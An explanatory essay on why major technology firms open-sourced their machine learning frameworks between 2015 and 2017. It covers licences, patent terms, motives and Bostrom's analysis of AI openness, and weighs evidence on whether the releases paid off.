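# Why technology firms gave away their machine learning frameworks, and what Nick Bostrom's analysis of AI openness makes of it

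## What did the firms release, and what did they keep?

A machine learning framework is software for defining, training and running neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer tunes on examples until the function's outputs are close to the right ones. The framework provides the code for this tuning but contains no trained model. Between January 2015 and January 2017, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Baidu gave away frameworks, or substantial parts of them, under open source licences, which let anyone use, change and redistribute the code, sometimes on conditions. The firms' own engineers used much of this software.

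The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed such releases in "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development", a 2016 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that the journal Global Policy published in 2017. Bostrom asks whether openness in AI is good for the world. He lists private reasons a firm may have for being open, but treats private advantage as outside his question. The article never names TensorFlow, Torch or PyTorch, the best-known frameworks of the period, so the details of what the firms gave away have to come from their own announcements, the licence texts and the press of the time.

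### What a framework does

Willis (2015), in *TensorFlow*, a review of Google's framework for the news site LWN, worked through about the smallest example there is. The program generates 100 random points on the line y = 0.1x + 0.3, and the task is to recover the numbers 0.1 and 0.3 from the points alone. The user writes down a model, y = Wx + b, with W starting at a random value and b at zero. The user also writes down a measure of error, here the average squared gap between the model's predictions and the true values:

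L = (1/100) Σ (W·xᵢ + b − yᵢ)²

Finally, the user picks a training method, here gradient descent with a step size of 0.5. The framework then calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes as each parameter changes, and moves each parameter in the opposite direction, so W becomes W − 0.5·∂L/∂W and b changes in the same way. Willis's program repeats this 201 times.

One step can be worked out by hand for a single point, x = 0.5, where the true y is 0.35. If both parameters start at zero, the model predicts 0, which is 0.35 too low. The gradient is 2 × (−0.35) × 0.5 = −0.35 for W and 2 × (−0.35) = −0.7 for b. With a learning rate of 0.5, the new values are W = 0.175 and b = 0.35. The model now predicts 0.4375, which is less than 0.09 too high.

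Frameworks are useful for large networks such as Inception, Google's image recognition network of the time, which had 13.6 million parameters and 36,000 operations. *TensorFlow* (Abadi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2015), the white paper that accompanied the release, describes how the framework handles such a network. TensorFlow represents the network as a graph with one node for each operation. To compute the gradients, it traces the path back from the error to each parameter and, for every operation on the way, adds a node that applies the chain rule of calculus. To divide the work among chips, it simulates a run of the graph, using estimates of how long each operation and each transfer of data between chips would take, and assigns each operation to the chip that would finish it soonest. Researchers don't have to redo any of this themselves when they change the network.

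### The releases

Facebook came first, on 16 January 2015, the date of The Next Web's article *Facebook open-sources its deep-learning AI tools* (2015). It released add-on modules for Torch, an open library that academic labs and several rival firms already used, rather than a framework of its own. Ronan Collobert, Clement Farabet and Koray Kavukcuoglu wrote the version then current, Torch7, around 2010, according to Soumith Chintala's *PyTorch's design origins* (2023). Chintala was a Torch7 maintainer and a Facebook engineer.

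The main module sped up convolution, in which a small grid of weights (a kernel) slides across an image. Convolution takes up most of the computing time in training an image network. Facebook's code used the Fourier transform, which turns the sliding into plain multiplication but adds some overhead, so the gain depended heavily on the size of the kernel. Facebook reported a top speed 23.5 times that of cuDNN, the chipmaker NVIDIA's own library, for 13×13 kernels, but at best 1.84 times for 3×3 kernels. The Next Web reported only the larger figure. The release also included containers that split training across several graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once.

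Google's release of TensorFlow on 9 November 2015 was a bigger step, since this was a complete framework. Google had used its predecessor, DistBelief, internally since 2011. In *TensorFlow*, the announcement on Google's research blog, Dean and Monga (2015) explained that DistBelief depended so closely on Google's internal infrastructure that sharing research code with outsiders was nearly impossible. Google gave several figures for the improvement. Dean and Monga reported that TensorFlow was twice as fast as DistBelief on some benchmarks. Google put it at up to five times as fast in *TensorFlow*, a companion post for the general public, and Abadi and colleagues reported a sixfold gain in training time for Inception.

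Microsoft put its Computational Network Toolkit, CNTK, on its own CodePlex site in April 2015 under an academic licence. On 25 January 2016 it moved the toolkit to GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, and opened it to everyone (Constellation Research, *Microsoft Makes Another Open-Source Move with Its Machine Learning Technology*, 2016). In October 2016 Microsoft renamed it the Cognitive Toolkit and, according to Feldman's *Microsoft Opens Up Deep Learning Toolkit* (2016), began to treat it as a supported product instead of a research project.

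In January 2016, the Chinese search company Baidu released Warp-CTC, a component for training speech recognition systems. VentureBeat described it as a library with optional links to Torch. Baidu released its full framework, PaddlePaddle, on 1 September 2016. SiliconANGLE's *China's Baidu to open-source its deep learning AI platform* (2016) reported that Baidu's engineers had already used PaddlePaddle for years, and that Amazon had by then also released its own tool, DSSTNE.

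PyTorch came last. Contributors to Torch7 began the groundwork in early 2016, and Microsoft's *World-class PyTorch support on Azure* dates a first release to October of that year. The PyTorch team counts from the public launch on 19 January 2017, after Bostrom's 2016 report. PyTorch's licence file shows its descent from Torch. The copy on the package site Gemfury lists Facebook, DeepMind, New York University, NEC Laboratories and the Idiap Research Institute among the copyright holders.

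### The licences

Google released TensorFlow under the Apache 2.0 licence, and Microsoft moved CNTK to the MIT licence. Both licences let users build commercial products on the code without paying or asking permission. The important differences between the firms' terms concerned patents, because a firm that lets people copy its program could still sue them for using it if it holds patents on what the program does.

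Apache 2.0 deals with this by adding a patent licence. Users lose that licence if they sue claiming that the software infringes a patent, but not if they sue over anything else. The analyst firm RedMonk classes this as a "weak" retaliation clause.

Facebook's patent clause was much stronger. By default, Facebook used the permissive BSD licence and attached a separate grant of patent rights. Slatkin (2015), in *Facebook updated their open source patent clause*, compares the original grant for fbcunn, the package that held the Torch modules, word by word with its successor. Under the original terms, the patent licence ended automatically and without notice for anyone who claimed that Facebook infringed any patent, "whether or not such claim is related to the Software". It also ended for anyone who claimed that one of Facebook's patents was invalid. For example, a start-up that used fbcunn to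 sort photographs would have lost its patent licence for fbcunn if it accused Facebook of infringing the start-up's unrelated patent on video compression. It would still have had permission to copy the code under the BSD licence, but Facebook could have sued it for patent infringement.

Facebook revised the grant on 10 April 2015, explaining that several of the old terms had caused confusion (Facebook, 2015). The new version dropped the penalty for challenging a patent's validity, and a user whom Facebook sued first could now file an unrelated counterclaim without losing the grant. But it covered only patents that the software standing alone necessarily infringed, and a lawsuit by a user's subsidiary or agent could now end the licence too. The main condition remained that anyone who started a patent suit against Facebook, on any subject, lost the grant. Facebook later attached the same text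 to Caffe2, another of its frameworks (Facebook, *Additional Grant of Patent Rights Version 2*). The company did not drop the condition for React, its popular tool for building web pages, until September 2017, when it moved React and many other projects to the MIT licence (IPWatchdog, *Facebook drops efficient infringement clause from its React software license*, 2017).

None of this mattered to most students and researchers, since they had no patents to assert. But a company with a patent portfolio in effect gave Facebook protection against lawsuits in exchange for using the modules.

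### What stayed inside

None of the releases included the data the firms used to train their products. The examples that Google shipped with TensorFlow used standard public datasets such as MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small images). Several people at the time thought the real advantage lay in data. Andrew Ng, then Baidu's chief scientist, called data "a more defensive barrier" in an interview that SiliconANGLE quoted. Lukas Biewald, the founder of the start-up CrowdFlower, made the same point about Google in BigDATAwire's *Why Google Open Sourced Deep Learning Library TensorFlow* (2015), and expected more firms to open their algorithms as algorithms came to matter less. This view suited Biewald's business, which organised crowds of online workers to do small data tasks, but Ng had no such stake in it.

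The trained models behind the products also stayed private. TensorFlow came with example networks that a user could train from scratch. The first release did not include Google's complete image recognition model, but Dean and Monga promised it "soon", which shows that Google did not regard every trained model as a secret. The release contained no part of the systems that served Search or Translate.

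The first public version of TensorFlow could use several GPUs in one computer, but it could not train a network across many computers. Abadi and colleagues describe two versions inside Google, a local one and a distributed one that could spread work over hundreds of machines. They call the public code a "reference implementation". Willis confirmed in December 2015 that the library ran only on a single machine, and cited a reviewer, Matt Mayo, who thought this made it little different from existing open libraries such as Theano. Microsoft's CNTK could already train across machines when it reached GitHub, and Microsoft advertised that it scaled across more GPU machines than any other public toolkit.

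Google added distributed training to the public version of TensorFlow on 13 April 2016, with version 0.8. In *Announcing TensorFlow 0.8*, Murray (2016) called it one of the features that users had requested most, and reported training Inception to 78% accuracy in under 65 hours on 100 GPUs, 56 times as fast as on a single GPU. There is little evidence that Google held the feature back for five months to handicap competitors. The internal version ran on Google's own system for scheduling work in its data centres, which outsiders did not have, so some rewriting was probably unavoidable. The first release also lacked EEG, a tool that Google's engineers used to find bottlenecks in a running program.

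Code written for a hundred GPUs is of little use to someone who has one. Google kept its data centres, and *Google Stakes Its Future on a Piece of Software* (MIT Technology Review, 2017) describes the company's specialised processors, which ran TensorFlow faster and with less power.

Google also kept the right to decide which changes entered the official version of TensorFlow, though anyone could copy the code and alter the copy. Gary Bradski, the president of the open source computer vision project OpenCV, warned in The New York Times that the platform would "live or die" by how Google handled this, a comment Wired Campus repeated in *What Google's New Open-Source Software Means for Artificial-Intelligence Research*. Google spokesman Jason Freidenfelds told Clark, in *Google sprints ahead in AI building blocks, leaving rivals wary*, that outsiders could have a say in which changes went in,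 but Google had no plans to put the software under a neutral structure.

### The reasons the firms gave

The firms' most common reason was faster exchange of ideas. In a public post that SiliconANGLE (2015) attributes to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, Google said it hoped researchers would share working code as well as papers. Facebook argued that science speeds up when scientists share their tools along with their results. Microsoft's wording on GitHub, which The Register quoted in *Microsoft releases deep learning toolkit on GitHub* (2016), was close to Google's. One would expect a company to give this reason in an announcement whatever its other motives, but sharing code does address practical problems. A paper often leaves out details that another laboratory needs to repeat the work, and Dean and Monga's complaint about DistBelief describes an obstacle that Google's own researchers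 faced.

Google also openly wanted outside help. On the TensorFlow website, it asked volunteers to write interfaces for languages such as Go, Java and R, and Abadi and colleagues hoped for a "vibrant shared community". A VentureBeat journalist, rather than Facebook itself, suggested that outsiders might improve Facebook's modules and that the company might find new recruits among them. In the same article, Chintala talked about speed and ease of use.

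The firms' statements differ most on hiring. Xu Wei, who led the development of PaddlePaddle, told SiliconANGLE that the release would make people see Baidu as a leader and so "attract more talent". Google's announcements don't give this reason. Outsiders ascribed it to Google, among them The Register, in *Google open sources machine learning software* (2015), and Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who called the release "part of a platform ploy" to draw developers and new staff. This is a guess, though it may well be right, and Xu's candour makes it more plausible.

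The Register's *China's Google clone Baidu also open-sources its AI blueprints* (2016) presented the releases of Baidu, Google and Facebook as bids to become the standard in a growing market. The closest statement from Google is by Greg Corrado, a senior scientist there, who said in a launch video that there should be "one set of tools". He meant that researchers and product engineers should share a single system, so that nobody has to rewrite a working idea before it goes into a product. That aim is narrower than getting the whole industry to use Google's software, though a tool that serves both groups would help with that too.

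By 2017 the press was also citing cloud computing, the renting out of computers over the internet, as a reason for the release. MIT Technology Review argued that TensorFlow was helping Google win customers from Amazon and Microsoft, because programs built with it were especially easy to move to Google's cloud. The 2015 announcements did not mention this. Murray's post of April 2016 did point readers to Google's new cloud service for training TensorFlow models, so the connection was public by then, though the post did not present it as a reason for the release.

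Reza Zadeh, a former Google employee who ran the start-up Matroid, gave Clark a historical explanation. About a decade earlier, Google had published papers on its systems for storing and processing very large amounts of data, but had not released the code. Engineers at Yahoo and elsewhere used the papers to build their own version, Hadoop, and other companies made a business of it. "They've learned from that," Zadeh said. By his account, Google released TensorFlow partly because its ideas would spread anyway, and it preferred that they spread through its own software.

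## What does Bostrom say about why firms are open?

Bostrom mentions the frameworks in only one sentence of *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. Near the start, he notes that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu have each released platforms under open source licences on which researchers and students can build machine learning systems. In the same paragraph he describes how open the leading developers were at the time. Their researchers spoke at conferences, posted papers online and sometimes published code, and staff who changed jobs took ideas with them. He calls this "a high but not maximal degree of openness". As an extreme example of greater openness, he imagines laboratories with always-on webcams and microphones, so that outsiders could follow research conversations and management meetings.

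Bostrom therefore presents the releases as a fact about current practice and gives no motive for them. He names no framework, even in his notes or references, though people sometimes say he cites TensorFlow as a case of self-interested openness. The earlier report version, Bostrom (2016), does not name one either.

The releases also fall short of openness in Bostrom's default sense, which means promptly and continuously releasing all relevant code and platforms, and freely publishing ideas. He treats openness as a matter of degree along several dimensions, so a firm can be open about its tools but not its data.

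### The private incentives

Bostrom lists the incentives while discussing whether a rule that pushed AI developers towards openness would slow research down. The worry comes from an economic tradition he traces to Joseph Schumpeter. Once an idea exists, society gains most in the short run if everyone can use it, but a firm that can't profit from its ideas has less reason to look for new ones. Bostrom replies that firms would still have some reasons to do research. Most of his list therefore explains why a firm would continue its research if it had to share the results, and only part of it explains why a firm would share results voluntarily.

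One incentive is to build absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to understand and use the research of others, which it develops by doing original research. *Innovation and Learning* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1989) assumes that firms do research partly to learn from competitors and from university and government laboratories. On this assumption, leaks of knowledge between firms can raise an industry's research spending, whereas the traditional result was that they lower it. For example, a company with its own speech recognition team can quickly use a rival's paper on speech, while a company without one may not see which parts matter. But the team would learn just as much if the company kept its own code secret, so absorptive capacity may explain why Baidu did research but not why it released PaddlePaddle.

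Lead time has a similar weakness. Copying an idea takes time and effort, so the firm that had it first has the market to itself for a while, even if no law stops others from using the idea. This reduces a firm's losses from sharing but doesn't make sharing profitable. Lead time also protects ideas better than code. A rival that reads about a training method still has to write and debug its own version, but it can run a downloaded framework the same day.

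The idea of trading on early knowledge comes from the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1971). His example is Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years pursuing people who copied it, with little success. Whitney was the first to know that the cotton trade was about to change, so he could instead have made money by buying land suited to cotton, or by investing in the firms that would store and ship it, before others saw the change coming. This incentive does favour publication, because the speculator profits only once the news is out and prices move.

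Hirshleifer also described the limits of such speculation. An inventor may have little money to bet with, and unrelated events may push the price the wrong way. The size of the price change also need not be related to the invention's value. For example, a small improvement in locomotives might lead planners to reroute a railway and transform the price of land along it. He concluded that speculative profits might be more than enough to reward invention, or far too small. A technology firm could buy shares in a chipmaker before releasing software that needs a lot of chips, but nothing in the announcements suggests that any of the four did so.

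Complementary assets fit the frameworks much better. These are things the firm owns that become more valuable when the free item spreads. Bostrom gives two examples. A mining company that invents a way to extract hard-to-reach ore profits from its own deposits even if other companies copy the technique, though it would usually earn more if they had to pay. A software firm, by contrast, can gain from copying. It may give its program away to create demand for consulting and technical support, which it is well placed to sell because it wrote the program.

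Google was in both positions, because TensorFlow was useful in its own products whoever else had it, and every outside user was a possible customer for its cloud service. Bostrom does not mention cloud computing, but his note on complementary assets lists examples such as manufacturing capacity, distribution networks, after-sales service and brands. In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Habibi (2025) reviews the economic literature on why firms open their software and reports that most of it points to free software attracting buyers to a firm's other products.

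Skill signalling is the incentive that Bostrom connects most closely with AI. He notes that volunteers write open source software partly to show their ability, which can raise their market value. He thinks the same motive is strong among AI researchers, and probably strongest among the most capable young ones, who have the most to gain from it. They prefer employers who let them publish, so a firm that wants to hire them has a reason to be open that is "quite independent of any altruistic concern" with science or the general welfare. This and the software firm's support business are the clearest reasons on his list for a company to share work it could have kept private.

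The evidence for this incentive is fairly thin. The study Bostrom cites is an unpublished working paper on open source programmers, and for AI researchers he offers his own judgement. The incentive also supports only a limited kind of openness. Researchers need to show their work, so the firm has to give up trade secrecy, but he notes that it can still take out patents. Facebook's patent terms for its Torch modules are compatible with this. Researchers can also build a reputation through papers without their employer releasing a whole framework, though the engineers who wrote the framework probably can't.

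### What he leaves out

Bostrom returns briefly to private benefits in his conclusion, where he mentions recruitment again and adds two others. Openness lets managers measure in-house research against external standards, which is difficult if no outsider sees it, and lets a project gain prestige by showing off its achievements. He then sets all of these effects aside as "not covered in the present analysis", so quoting the list as his theory of corporate behaviour gives it more weight than he did.

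He also leaves out the aim of setting an industry standard, which the press attributed to the firms at the time. A firm whose framework becomes the standard can steer what others build on it. Bostrom comes closest to this in a note about who benefits from free software, where he says that devices running the open source operating system Android typically also come with proprietary software. He adds, citing Stephen Maurer, that many open source projects are now mainly joint ventures in which large companies share development costs. Both remarks describe firms using free software for commercial ends, but he makes them to explain what ordinary users get out of it.

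Research on open source, by contrast, treats standards and market position as ordinary commercial motives. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2024) draws on earlier studies in which companies used open source to influence industry standards or undercut a rival's product. The company that hosts a project typically controls its intellectual property and employs its maintainers, so it can release the code and still control the project.

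### Three separate claims

Bostrom claims that openness can benefit the firm that practises it. One plausible mechanism is enough to support that claim. It does not follow that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu opened their frameworks because they expected to benefit, or that such openness will end when the benefit does. Those conclusions need evidence that he does not offer.

To show that the firms acted for profit, one needs to know how they made the decision. Osborne studied 43 cases in which companies donated AI software to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open source projects, using the companies' technical pitches before the donation, later blog posts, a questionnaire and interviews. The study found commercial aims, such as attracting outside contributors and reducing development costs. But individual developers inside the companies had often championed the donations,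 which makes it hard to attribute a motive to the firm. An engineer may want a release for reputation or principle, while the executive who approves it is thinking about costs.

The evidence on why firms released their frameworks consists mostly of statements, some made years after the announcements. Osborne quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta (formerly Facebook), who told shareholders in 2023 that the wide use of PyTorch had "been very valuable for us" because it helped Meta use outside research. This is decent evidence that PyTorch benefited the company, but weaker evidence of why Facebook released it, since Zuckerberg was speaking six years later to shareholders, who want to hear about returns. Meta's Nick Clegg was blunter in 2023, writing that "Openness isn't altruism", but he was writing about the release of a trained language model, not a framework.

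The prediction that openness will end when it stops being profitable also assumes that profit is the only thing keeping the firm open, and that the firm can change course without losing too many staff or too much goodwill. Studies of language models offer some support. Habibi found that for every ten additional points by which a new model led the best existing open one on a 100-point benchmark, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to open it. Developers who keep what they can sell would produce this pattern, but so would developers who fear misuse of their strongest models. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, note that Meta made the parameters of its Llama models widely available through 2025 but did not do so for Muse Spark in 2026. Both pieces of evidence concern trained models, which a developer can sell access to directly, so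 the case for closing a framework could be quite different.

### The commercially optimal level

Bostrom separates two ways AI development could become more open. One is a general rule, such as a change in patent law, a regulation or a cultural norm. A rule affects every developer, so it may reduce what all of them expect to earn from research, and therefore how much they spend on it. But developers would no longer have to negotiate around each other's patents, and researchers in different organisations would duplicate less work. He finds no general answer to which effect is larger. He thinks slightly slower progress might be worth accepting, because existing technology would be cheaper and would spread faster, but a large slowdown would plausibly outweigh those gains.

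The other way is for one developer to open up alone. Bostrom's example is a laboratory that, perhaps out of altruism, chooses more openness than would be "commercially optimal". He assumes the laboratory would otherwise have spent the lost money on consumption that didn't affect technology. Since no rule reduces the rewards for research in this case, there is a stronger argument that openness speeds progress. It still isn't certain, and he cites a growth model by Gilles Saint-Paul in which free innovation can crowd out so much proprietary innovation that growth slows. On balance, he thinks it plausible that a philanthropic funder would speed progress more through open science, at least in theoretical work and process innovations rather than products that compete directly with commercial ones.

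Bostrom evaluates openness beyond the commercially optimal level. If Google earned more by releasing TensorFlow than it would have earned by keeping it, the release was part of that level and doesn't count as extra openness. This is an inference from his set-up, since he never applies the distinction to platforms and in his summary he writes more loosely of developers becoming "incrementally more open". But the assumption about lost money makes sense only if openness costs the developer something. A profitable release isn't evidence of what firms do when openness is expensive, though it may still do the world a great deal of good or harm, because free software spreads in the same way whatever its owner's reasons.

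### A worked example

The baseline depends on the market, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a firm could license its framework for $20 million a year. If it gives the framework away, it loses this income, but more researchers want to work there. It can hire 60 of them for $150,000 a year less each than it would otherwise pay, which saves $9 million. The framework also brings 2,000 new customers to the firm's cloud service, each worth $8,000 a year in profit, or $16 million. The release is worth $25 million a year, against $20 million for the licences, so managers who cared only about profit would choose it.

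Now suppose a rival offers the free framework on its own cloud. The rival gets 1,000 of the 2,000 new customers and takes 500 of the firm's existing ones. That costs the firm 1,500 × $8,000 = $12 million and leaves a cloud gain of $4 million. The release is now worth only $13 million, so the firm does better to sell licences. The two options are equal at 625 lost customers, because 625 × $8,000 is $5 million, the release's original lead over selling licences.

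The firm might also release most of the framework but hold back the part that spreads training over many machines. Assume nobody would pay for that part alone. The release impresses researchers a little less, so the hiring gain falls to $8 million, but the rival's service is also less attractive and takes only 375 customers, worth $3 million.

| Invented figures, $ million a year | Licence income | Hiring gain | Net cloud gain | Total |
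|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep closed | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Release all, no rival | 0 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Release all, with rival | 0 | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Release part, with rival | 0 | 8 | 13 | 21 |

When the firm has a rival in the market, the partial release is the best commercial choice. Releasing everything would cost the firm $8 million a year, and only the additional release would count as openness beyond the baseline.

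But competition does not always push a firm towards secrecy. Xu and colleagues model a developer that charges another company to use its trained model in an application and expects a competitor to arrive later. Openness makes the developer's model easier to adapt, so the customer uses it more, but it also makes the competitor's model easier to adopt. Under some conditions, the best level of openness falls and then rises as the customer's experience with the model becomes more valuable. If the experience is worth little, the developer opens fully, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave. If it is worth more, the developer restricts openness to keep the customer. If it is worth a great deal, the customer has a good reason to stay, so the developer can lower its fee and open up again, though not completely.

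Habibi adds a benefit that the table omits, which is that outsiders improve the free software. In Habibi's model, the firms most likely to open their software have many uses for the technology but only a modest share of all its uses. A firm with few products that use the technology gains little from outsiders' improvements and would rather have the immediate revenue, while a firm that owns most of these products can make nearly all of the improvements itself.

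## Did giving the frameworks away pay?

Whether a release paid depends on how the firm's earnings compare with what it would have earned by keeping its framework secret, which nobody can observe. The available studies address narrower questions about pay, share prices and who contributes code, and few of them are specifically about frameworks.

### Hiring

The best evidence that openness saves an employer money comes from biology. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared the job offers that each of a group of biologists with doctorates had received. Among offers to the same person, those from employers that let their scientists publish tended to come with lower pay. The pattern did not appear in comparisons between people, because the ablest scientists get both more money and more freedom. AI researchers may well make the same trade, but Stern studied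 permission to publish papers, which a firm can grant without releasing any software.

In a working paper that Bostrom cites, Il-Horn Hann and colleagues found that contributors to the open source Apache web server project earned more if they reached a higher rank, but that making more contributions did not by itself raise their pay. This supports the idea that public work signals skill. But the higher pay went to the programmers, and an employer benefits only if programmers accept less money now in return for a better reputation later.

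Apple is the usual example from AI. After years of keeping its research secret, its head of AI research told a machine learning conference in December 2016 that Apple's staff would be able to publish. Apple's managers probably thought secrecy was putting off recruits. We don't know how many people the company gained, and here too the change concerned papers rather than frameworks.

The evidence that the frameworks helped firms hire is anecdotal. In *Igniting Innovation*, Yue and Nagle (2025) think it likely that PyTorch's reputation helped Meta hire good engineers at lower pay, but they add that evidence is scarce. Drawing on Langenkamp's interviews with 23 people in the field, Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell report several stories of users who became major contributors and then got jobs with the project's sponsor. They did not measure how often this happened.

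No study seems to isolate the effect of a framework release on hiring, and doing so would be difficult. Comparing the offers that Google's candidates accepted before and after it released TensorFlow in November 2015 would not be enough, because two months later Google's DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten a professional Go player, which must also have attracted applicants.

### Share prices

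Emery, Lim and Ye (2024), in *The Private Value of Open-Source Innovation*, tried to put a price on released code. They took 29,543 projects that listed American companies made public on GitHub between 2015 and 2023, and looked at each company's share price over the three days from the release. The projects include software of every kind, from small code samples to large systems. The value of a release is

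value = (1/N) × E[v | R] × M

Here M is the company's market value the day before the release, N is the number of projects it released on the release day, and R is the return on its shares minus the market's return. E[v | R] is the part of R that the method attributes to the release, and it treats the rest as noise.

The average release was valued at about $843,000 and the median at about $562,000, in 2023 dollars. The total was nearly $25 billion, with Amazon and Microsoft at almost $8 billion each, Meta at $2.3 billion and Google's parent company, Alphabet, at $1.8 billion. The researchers used a language model to score how closely each project related to various topics, then multiplied these scores by the project's value. The two AI topics had the highest averages, at about $881,000 and $824,000. But these averages aren't adjusted for company size, and because the formula multiplies by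 market value, the same percentage gain is worth more at a large company like Alphabet than at a small one.

Some evidence suggests that the method picks up real information. Projects that later became more popular on GitHub had higher estimated values at release. When Emery and colleagues gave each project a random release date in the same year and repeated the analysis 500 times, they never got as strong a relationship. So investors seem to have some idea which releases matter more.

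The method cannot show whether releases pay on balance, because it assumes that every release has a positive value, on the grounds that a firm would not release code at a loss. With this assumption, it attributes an average gain of 0.27% to the release, although the average return over the three days was 0.12%. Even in the worst 1% of cases, where the shares fell by more than 9%, it assigns the release a gain.

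The estimates also combine the value of the software with the value of making it open. Investors who learn from a release that a company has built an excellent tool may bid up its shares, even if the company would have made more money by selling the tool.

The dollar amounts look wrong as well. Apple was worth roughly $500 billion or more throughout the period. A gain of only 0.04%, the tenth percentile in the sample, would come to $200 million, but Apple's 236 releases average $4.5 million. Dividing by the number of releases on the same day can't explain the gap, since Apple made only about 26 a year. Reading the published figures as thousands of dollars would close the gap, but it would also raise the total to an unbelievable $25 trillion. The comparisons between projects are therefore more useful than the amounts.

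One of those comparisons bears on Bostrom's complementary assets. The language model also scored each project from 0 to 1 for how far it complemented the company's commercial products. Other things being equal, projects with a score of 1 were worth almost a fifth less than those with a score of 0. Projects that scored at least 0.5 made up 54% of the sample, but for the average company they accounted for only 28% of the value of its released code. Emery and colleagues conclude that complementarity is not a main driver of value.

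This counts against the view that companies gain mostly by drawing customers to their other products, but two problems weaken the evidence. As the researchers acknowledge, companies may open the highly complementary projects because they complement something, and keep similar code closed when it doesn't. The score also contrasts complements with standalone products. TensorFlow works well on its own, so a framework like it might get a low score even though it brings customers to Google's cloud.

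Some power to exclude competitors apparently remains valuable even when the code is free. In two other comparisons, companies that faced less competition got more value from their releases, and projects under copyleft licences, which require people who build on the code to open their own versions too, were worth about 10% more than projects under permissive licences such as those of TensorFlow and PyTorch. Both results fit the example in the previous section, in which a rival's cloud service made a full release unprofitable.

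Emery and colleagues also found that companies with more valuable releases grew faster afterwards. Doubling the value of a year's releases was associated with about 0.8% more growth in sales over three years, and about the same for employment growth. The comparison controls for company size and industry, but a company with good prospects may both grow faster and release better software.

### How TensorFlow lost the researchers

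The firms may also have hoped to set the standard. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell list indirect control over the field among the reasons large companies pay for open source software. For example, a company can choose which chips a framework supports by default.

A standard did emerge. In 2016 several frameworks had large shares of the market, but by 2022 Western practitioners had settled on PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, a newer framework from Google. All 23 people interviewed used at least one of them.

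But Google's early lead did not last. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell cite figures from the website Papers with Code showing that in June 2022, 62% of the public code released with research papers used PyTorch, 7% used TensorFlow and 1% used JAX. These figures leave out commercial products, where TensorFlow may have held up better. The two researchers thought the figures also understated the growing use of JAX, which DeepMind had adopted.

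Several interviewees said they had left TensorFlow because it was harder to learn than PyTorch. In TensorFlow's original design, the user had to finish the graph of operations before running any of it, so a line of code that multiplied two numbers gave no answer until the graph ran. PyTorch ran each line immediately, so a researcher could print a value halfway through to look for a mistake. Researchers could also use ordinary loops and conditions to change the network from one example to the next, which is useful if, say, the network has to follow the grammatical structure of each sentence.

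TensorFlow's approach was more efficient, and PyTorch at first had poor support for commercial systems. Researchers still preferred PyTorch's convenience, and Google eventually adopted its style in TensorFlow 2.0. Interviews with 23 people can't establish how much this difference mattered, but Google's decision to copy the feature suggests its engineers thought it mattered a good deal.

Both frameworks were free, so researchers who switched lost only the time it took to learn the other one. Google still decided what went into TensorFlow, but that control was worth less as users left. This doesn't prove the release was a mistake, because if Google had kept TensorFlow private, researchers might have settled on Torch or another open framework even sooner.

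### What Meta gained by giving up control

PyTorch allows a more precise test of what control is worth, because Meta gave up some control while the software stayed free. In September 2022 Meta announced it would move PyTorch to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation. A board would decide the project's business and overall strategy. Its first members came from Meta, Nvidia, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD.

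Yue and Nagle describe this as a change in control rights but not in access rights. Access rights let people use a technology, and PyTorch's licence already gave them to everyone. Control rights are the power to decide how the technology develops. A company without control rights risks hold-up, meaning that whoever has them may later exploit the work the company has put in.

Suppose a chipmaker would have to spend $10 million to make PyTorch run well on its chips, and would earn $15 million if PyTorch kept supporting them. With a 10% chance that Meta later drops the support, the expected income is $13.5 million and the work is worth doing. With a 40% chance, the expected income is $9 million, so the chipmaker doesn't do the work. It could legally copy PyTorch and maintain its own version, but most users would stay with the official one. A company that builds a photo app on PyTorch faces less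 risk, because it depends on the general commands that everyone uses, and Meta is unlikely to change those much.

If this is right, the move to the foundation should have encouraged chipmakers more than other companies. Yue and Nagle tested this prediction with records of 4,138 people who contributed to PyTorch between April 2020 and September 2023, identifying their employers from email addresses and online profiles. About a third of the contributors worked for Meta. Meta's staff also made 71% of all PyTorch commits (recorded changes to the code) up to 2024.

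Yue and Nagle treated April to September 2022 as a transition, since some companies already knew of the plan, and compared the months before it with the months after. The chance that a contributor from an outside company was active in a given month rose from 11.2% to 15.0%. They call this an increase of about 25%, but they divide the rise by the later figure. Divided by the earlier figure, it is about 34%. Relative to contributors with no known company, the rise after the transition is not statistically significant, so the rise is weak evidence on its own.

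The difference between types of company is much clearer. The surge of interest in AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 could still explain it, so Yue and Nagle made the same comparison for TensorFlow, which Google continued to control. The percentages below are calculated from their estimates and exclude Meta's staff on PyTorch and Google's on TensorFlow.

| Contributors active in a given month | Before | After | Change in points |
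|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers, PyTorch | 10.2% | 19.9% | +9.7 |
| Other companies, PyTorch | 12.3% | 10.5% | −1.9 |
| Chipmakers, TensorFlow | 17.8% | 14.3% | −3.5 |
| Other companies, TensorFlow | 9.5% | 4.2% | −5.3 |

Relative to other companies, chipmakers gained 11.6 points on PyTorch and 1.8 on TensorFlow. The difference of 9.8 points is the estimated effect of the move and is statistically significant. Yue and Nagle report that chipmakers' participation rose by 47%, but their estimates imply that it roughly doubled.

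The comparison rules out a general rise in chipmakers' interest in AI software, but it is weaker evidence against a rise in their interest in PyTorch specifically. By 2022 most researchers used PyTorch, so a chipmaker that wanted to challenge Nvidia had good reason to work on it whoever was in charge. The timing supports the hold-up explanation, because chipmakers' contributions began to rise in the spring, well before ChatGPT's release.

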